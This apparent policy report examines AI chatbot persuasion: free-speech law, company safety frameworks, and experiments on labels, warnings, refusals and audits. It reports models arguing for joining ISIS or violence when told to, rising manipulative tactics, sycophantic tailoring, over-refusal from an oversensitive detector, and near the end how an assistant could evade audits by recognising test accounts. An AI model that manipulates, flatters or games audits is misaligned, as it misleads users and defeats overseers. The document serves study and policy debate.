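Constitutions protect political persuasion more strongly than other kinds of speech, and in the United States that protection covers many false statements. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that false statements don't lose protection merely because they are false. In August 2025, a federal court struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A law against misleading political arguments by chatbots would face the same free-speech objection, and would probably be harder to defend, because arguments are less clearly true or false than a faked recording.

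American governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. They can ban misleading adverts and require businesses to disclose plain facts, so a rule that AI shopping assistants must reveal commissions would probably survive a court challenge.

Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question open. Even if a chatbot has no rights, the company that runs it may have a right to express its views through the chatbot, and users have an interest in hearing arguments that a government dislikes.

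In experiments on conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting them. A company can add that instruction whenever it wants. Whether to require it by law is a hard choice, because an official would then have to decide which political claims were accurate, including claims about that official's own government.

### Honest persuasion by a powerful company

Suppose a company with hundreds of millions of users announces that it has instructed its chatbot to support one party whenever politics comes up, and the chatbot uses only accurate arguments. Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply, because the company isn't deceiving users or impairing their judgement. The chatbot says it is an AI, so it also complies with Article 50. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising requires labels on political adverts and the user's explicit consent before anyone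 targets them using personal data. It is less clear whether that regulation covers a company that slants its own product without being paid to.

One argument against regulating this is that the chatbot's users know what they are getting and can switch, just as readers who object to a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate can buy another paper. But this depends on there being alternatives that differ, which is doubtful if, as McKenna worries, a handful of companies dominate.

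Some countries have regulated broadcasters differently from newspapers. Britain requires television and radio news to be duly impartial, a rule that dates from when there were few channels. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to chatbots, because a regulator would have to judge the balance of countless private conversations about different questions. It would also give the regulator some of the power over political argument that people worry about AI companies having.

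A more modest rule would require companies to publish their chatbots' system prompts, as xAI promised to do after someone changed Grok's. Companies could still take sides, but rivals and journalists could read the instructions. Publishing the prompts wouldn't expose a slant that came from the model's training.

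## What do AI companies test, and which safeguards work?

Google DeepMind tests on human volunteers how well its models can manipulate people. xAI relies on a word game between two models, and OpenAI took persuasion off its list of severe risks in 2025. Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not measurably change how much it persuades them. Warning them that the AI may be trying to persuade them makes it considerably less persuasive, but warnings can also weaken honest arguments. Safeguards that a company builds into its own chatbot cannot stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

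### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A "critical capability level" is the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow.

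The company also sets an alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. If a model crosses the threshold, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model did reach the level, staff would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. An internal body would have to approve the safety case before the company released the model to outsiders. The safeguards might include further training, monitoring and action against users' accounts.

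The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory". It recommends less protection against theft for a model that reaches this level than for one that could automate AI research. The company argues that harm from manipulation unfolds slowly and society can defend itself in other ways, so very costly security would hold back innovation more than the risk justifies. This reasoning fits the evidence that most persuasion fades within months, but it applies less well to an operation in the last days before an election, which would leave little time for any defence.

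The definition lets the company decide which situations are high-stakes and how much change is substantial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the April 2026 update, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The framework also lets staff consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case another release would add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

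The same update introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons, AI research and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. So a model could make a minority of its users dependent, or slightly influence many voters, without reaching the only level that applies to manipulation.

### What the Gemini tests found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 British volunteers that had much the same design as the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues. When allowed to use manipulative tactics, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more on most measures than cards with arguments did.

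Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. The company found no sign that this made the newer model more effective, and the results came nowhere near the alert threshold. But the test was too small to show modest progress. It had 421 people in the groups that faced manipulation. Even if that many had talked with each model, and about 40% of them had signed a petition, the smallest difference in signing that the test could reliably detect would be roughly

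√(16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 421) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

A new model could be noticeably better than its predecessor at getting signatures and still show "no significant uplift". Several such gains in a row could add up to a large change that would not show up in any single comparison, which is a reason to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

King adds that in Google DeepMind's research, success in one subject didn't predict success in another, so a model that does poorly at changing views on policy might still be good at steering investments. The company plans to test voice, video and AI agents next.

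Under the framework, which covers only the outcomes of manipulation, the rise in manipulative tactics is something to monitor. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to focus on the process of influence, and by that standard the rise would matter in itself.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had also stayed below the threshold, reaching none of the framework's levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its chapter on testing safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

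### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The revised framework covers only risks that are severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

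Critics objected that this replaced a check before release with investigation afterwards. Investigators can close the account of a campaign that breaks the rules, but only if they notice it, and a campaign's request for "talking points" is hard to distinguish from a student's. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a chatbot could talk a population into a catastrophe, and a framework designed for events that kill thousands of people may be the wrong place for a risk that shows up as fraud, dependence or a slightly shifted vote. But this supports testing persuasion elsewhere, not testing it less. OpenAI must still assess harmful manipulation because it signed the EU's code of practice.

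Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about. That reason is weaker now that researchers have learned a good deal more, especially as a Claude model was the most persuasive of those tested in two sets of outside experiments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons.

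### xAI's word game

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does include a test for harmful manipulation. The company's stated worry is that a model with superhuman powers of manipulation could run large disinformation campaigns or damage a society's ability to work out what is true. The test it uses is MakeMeSay, which OpenAI developed. One model has to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word.

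Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, and its predecessor Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20's persuasiveness poses no significant risk, since it did badly on such a simple test.

A low score on MakeMeSay tells us very little about how well a model would persuade voters. The game rewards a model for steering a conversation towards an odd word without arousing suspicion. Changing someone's mind about a policy takes a different skill, which is coming up with plausible claims, and the person usually doesn't know that the model has a goal. Grok 4 did badly at the game, yet when Costello and colleagues instructed it to promote conspiracy theories to real people, it raised their belief in those theories by almost 21 points out of 100.

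The same document reports more useful tests. In one, xAI measured whether Grok gives different answers to users with opposite beliefs, for example about whether UFO sightings are evidence of aliens. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, about the same as Grok 4's. In another, Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2% of tests, compared with 8% for the intermediate version, Grok 4.1. Training against flattery therefore seems to have reduced the extreme problem of endorsing delusions, but hardly changed the ordinary tailoring of answers to users' beliefs, which affects many more people.

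### Will a model try?

A model that could manipulate people does no harm if it refuses to. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people when told to, without exposing anyone to propaganda. They told one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who started out firmly opposed, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and violent crimes.

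Many leading models often tried to persuade when asked, even on subjects such as terrorism where they would refuse to give practical help. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. GPT-4o-mini made a case for hitting random pedestrians with a wrench, arguing that the shock might start a conversation about safety. Companies had apparently trained their models to recognise requests for practical help, such as bomb-making instructions, without extending that training to requests to persuade someone to carry out an attack.

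Few people would act on GPT-4o-mini's argument, but Kowal and colleagues reply that an attempt that fails on one person may work on another, and that later models will probably argue better. They acknowledge that because the models were explicitly told to persuade, the results don't show whether a model would start manipulating people without being asked, or slowly build up a user's trust for some purpose of its own.

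These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.2's refusals in Costello and colleagues' later experiments suggest that a company can largely solve this problem if it decides to, at least for conspiracy theories. The companies whose models complied may have been less concerned because the researchers weren't asking for arguments in favour of violence.

In xAI's newer results, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of tests in which a system prompt encouraged various kinds of misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to Grok having become better at following system prompts. That improvement helps an honest operator who wants a shopping assistant to obey a rule against false urgency, but it helps a dishonest operator just as much.

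### Telling people it is an AI

EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether such a notice protects people. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a campaign's chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

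The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked with an AI. Three in ten of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

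The EU's labelling rule could still matter a great deal on a forum like the one where Zurich researchers posted invented life stories, because readers there assume they are talking to people. But a campaign that openly offers a chatbot loses nothing by labelling it as one.

### Telling people what it wants

The group that saw the chatbot's instructions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, reported arguing back more, and didn't leave early. The effect was in the same direction on all 60 policies.

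Participants who were shown the instructions rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties against it. A health service that disclosed the instructions for a chatbot promoting vaccination would presumably face the same reaction, and the chatbot would lose perhaps half its effect. The remaining half may be enough when the arguments are good. Campaigns with something to hide have the strongest reason to keep their instructions secret, so few will disclose them voluntarily.

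Operators could also lie on their disclosure cards. In the experiment, the researchers copied the real instructions onto the card, but an operator writing its own could describe a sales agent as "here to help you find the right product". The researchers therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Users may also stop reading the cards once every website has one, as many did with cookie notices.

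Disclosure did less in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot that merely listed those books first, so they removed about

(61.2 − 55.5) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8) ≈ 17%

of the effect of the promotion, and even that could be chance. Shoppers expect a shop to sell them things, and a mediocre book costs them little. People may guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of novel.

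### A lesson in a paragraph

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Before the conversation, some of their 3,208 American participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident and still be wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Everyone then talked with a model that tried to change their view of housing policy or another political question.

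Orchinik and Rand calculate that the paragraph reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. People apparently don't need to know a particular chatbot's position, as long as they remember that it might be designed to persuade them.

The figure of 48% is less solid than its narrow interval suggests. The researchers worked out a percentage for each topic and then averaged the percentages. They also averaged the effects in points, which gives a reduction of 2.06 points. In the groups without a warning, views moved by 8.42 points on average, so by this route the reduction is only

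2.06 ÷ 8.42 ≈ 24%.

The two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. The warning clearly works, but "between a quarter and a half" describes the results better than "half".

Anyone can give this kind of warning, including a school, an election authority or a phone maker, so a manipulative operator can't prevent it. But participants read it just before the conversation, and Orchinik and Rand don't report how long the protection lasts. Someone who heard the same warning in a lesson months earlier may not think of it when a chatbot recommends a candidate. They found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they didn't test how the warning affects useful persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

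### When the chatbot is right

Another experiment does show a drawback of warnings, which can make a chatbot less persuasive even when it argues for the expert view. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

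Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86, so the message removed

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the effect. The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34% to 22%. They hadn't stopped listening. Transcripts show that they wrote more and argued harder, as one would expect from people defending their side. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

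Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Any politician who dislikes what chatbots report can therefore make them less persuasive by calling them biased, whether or not they are, and several American politicians already do this. A company could counter such warnings by marketing its chatbot as sharing its users' politics. Those users would presumably be the hardest to warn, because they would see the warning as an attack by the other side.

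The disclosure in the British experiment may have a similar drawback, because it told people the chatbot's goal but gave them no help in telling its good arguments from its bad ones. A better safeguard would weaken false arguments more than true ones, as the instruction to be accurate did in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Orchinik and Rand want future research to look for warnings that make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Researchers could test a warning by giving it to people who then hear either a true argument or a false one, and comparing how much it reduces each argument's effect.

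### Refusals and open models

An operator who wants a chatbot to deceive people won't instruct it to be accurate, so companies try to train models to refuse. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) compared two ways of stopping a model from writing propaganda. The first was a system prompt telling GPT-4o to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda. When a user then asked for propaganda, a detector that the researchers had checked against human experts still classified 99% of the articles as propaganda.

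This looks like a contradiction of the accuracy results, but the situations differ. The participants who discussed conspiracy theories weren't trying to defeat the chatbot's instructions. In the propaganda test, the user was asking outright for what the system prompt prohibited. A sentence in a system prompt can protect a user from a chatbot, but it gives the public little protection from a user who wants propaganda. (GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may follow their system prompts more strictly.)

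Retraining worked better. The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. They showed it pairs of articles on the same subject and trained it to prefer the neutral article to the propagandistic one. It then wrote significantly less propaganda on request.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. Techniques such as loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving are common in propaganda, but also in honest political speeches and warnings about smoking. The researchers had trained their detector on news articles labelled as propaganda or not. When a model from the French company Mistral wrote articles under neutral instructions, the detector classed 24.5% of them as propaganda. Either the model writes that way unprompted or the detector is oversensitive. If the detector is oversensitive, a company that based its refusals on such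 a tool would turn away many ordinary writers.

Refusals have a larger weakness: they restrict only people who use the company's version of the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that once a model's weights are public, users may be able to remove any safeguards trained into it. The training that taught Llama to avoid propaganda would also teach it to produce propaganda if the preferences were swapped. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a model small enough to run on a laptop can be persuasive. Refusals will therefore stop casual misuse and make misuse harder for everyone else, but they won't stop a government or a well-organised fraud ring.

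Because warnings are given to the user rather than built into the model, they also apply to open models, provided the user realises they are interacting with an AI.

### Checking from outside

Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. The main evidence that this works is a case, not an experiment. After the Washington Post showed OpenAI how often ChatGPT relied on the Ballot Brief for election answers, the share of answers citing it fell from 22% to 4%, without anyone having to measure the effect on voters.

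Checking what a chatbot tells people is far cheaper than measuring what it does to them. Chatbots vary from one day to the next, so one changed answer proves nothing. But suppose half of a chatbot's answers on a tax proposal normally lean in favour and an auditor wants to be 80% sure of noticing a rise to 60%. That takes about

16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1² = 400 answers

before the change and 400 after it, which software can collect in an afternoon. An experiment on voters might need tens of thousands of people.

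Audits should also be best at catching the most effective kind of influence. Velez and colleagues conclude from their field experiment that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. If a chatbot argued at length for one party whenever someone asked about the election, any comparison of its answers would reveal the bias. Occasional hints would be harder to catch but would also have much less effect.

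An AI system can escape an audit. In that experiment, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against whatever the user already believed. With an auditor's blank account, it would have had no beliefs to argue against. An auditor who averaged the answers given to real users might also have found them balanced, because the assistant was pushing people in opposite directions. Auditors would need test accounts with different politics and a history of conversations. A company could still try to recognise those accounts and make its assistant behave well towards them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

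Audits barely interfere with useful persuasion, since they don't change what a health coach or a debunking tool tells its users, though a company might respond to bad publicity by making its chatbot evade all political questions. The main limit is that auditors can only test systems they can access. Journalists can question ChatGPT because it is open to the public, but they have no access to a fraud ring's private copy of an open model, which interacts only with victims.
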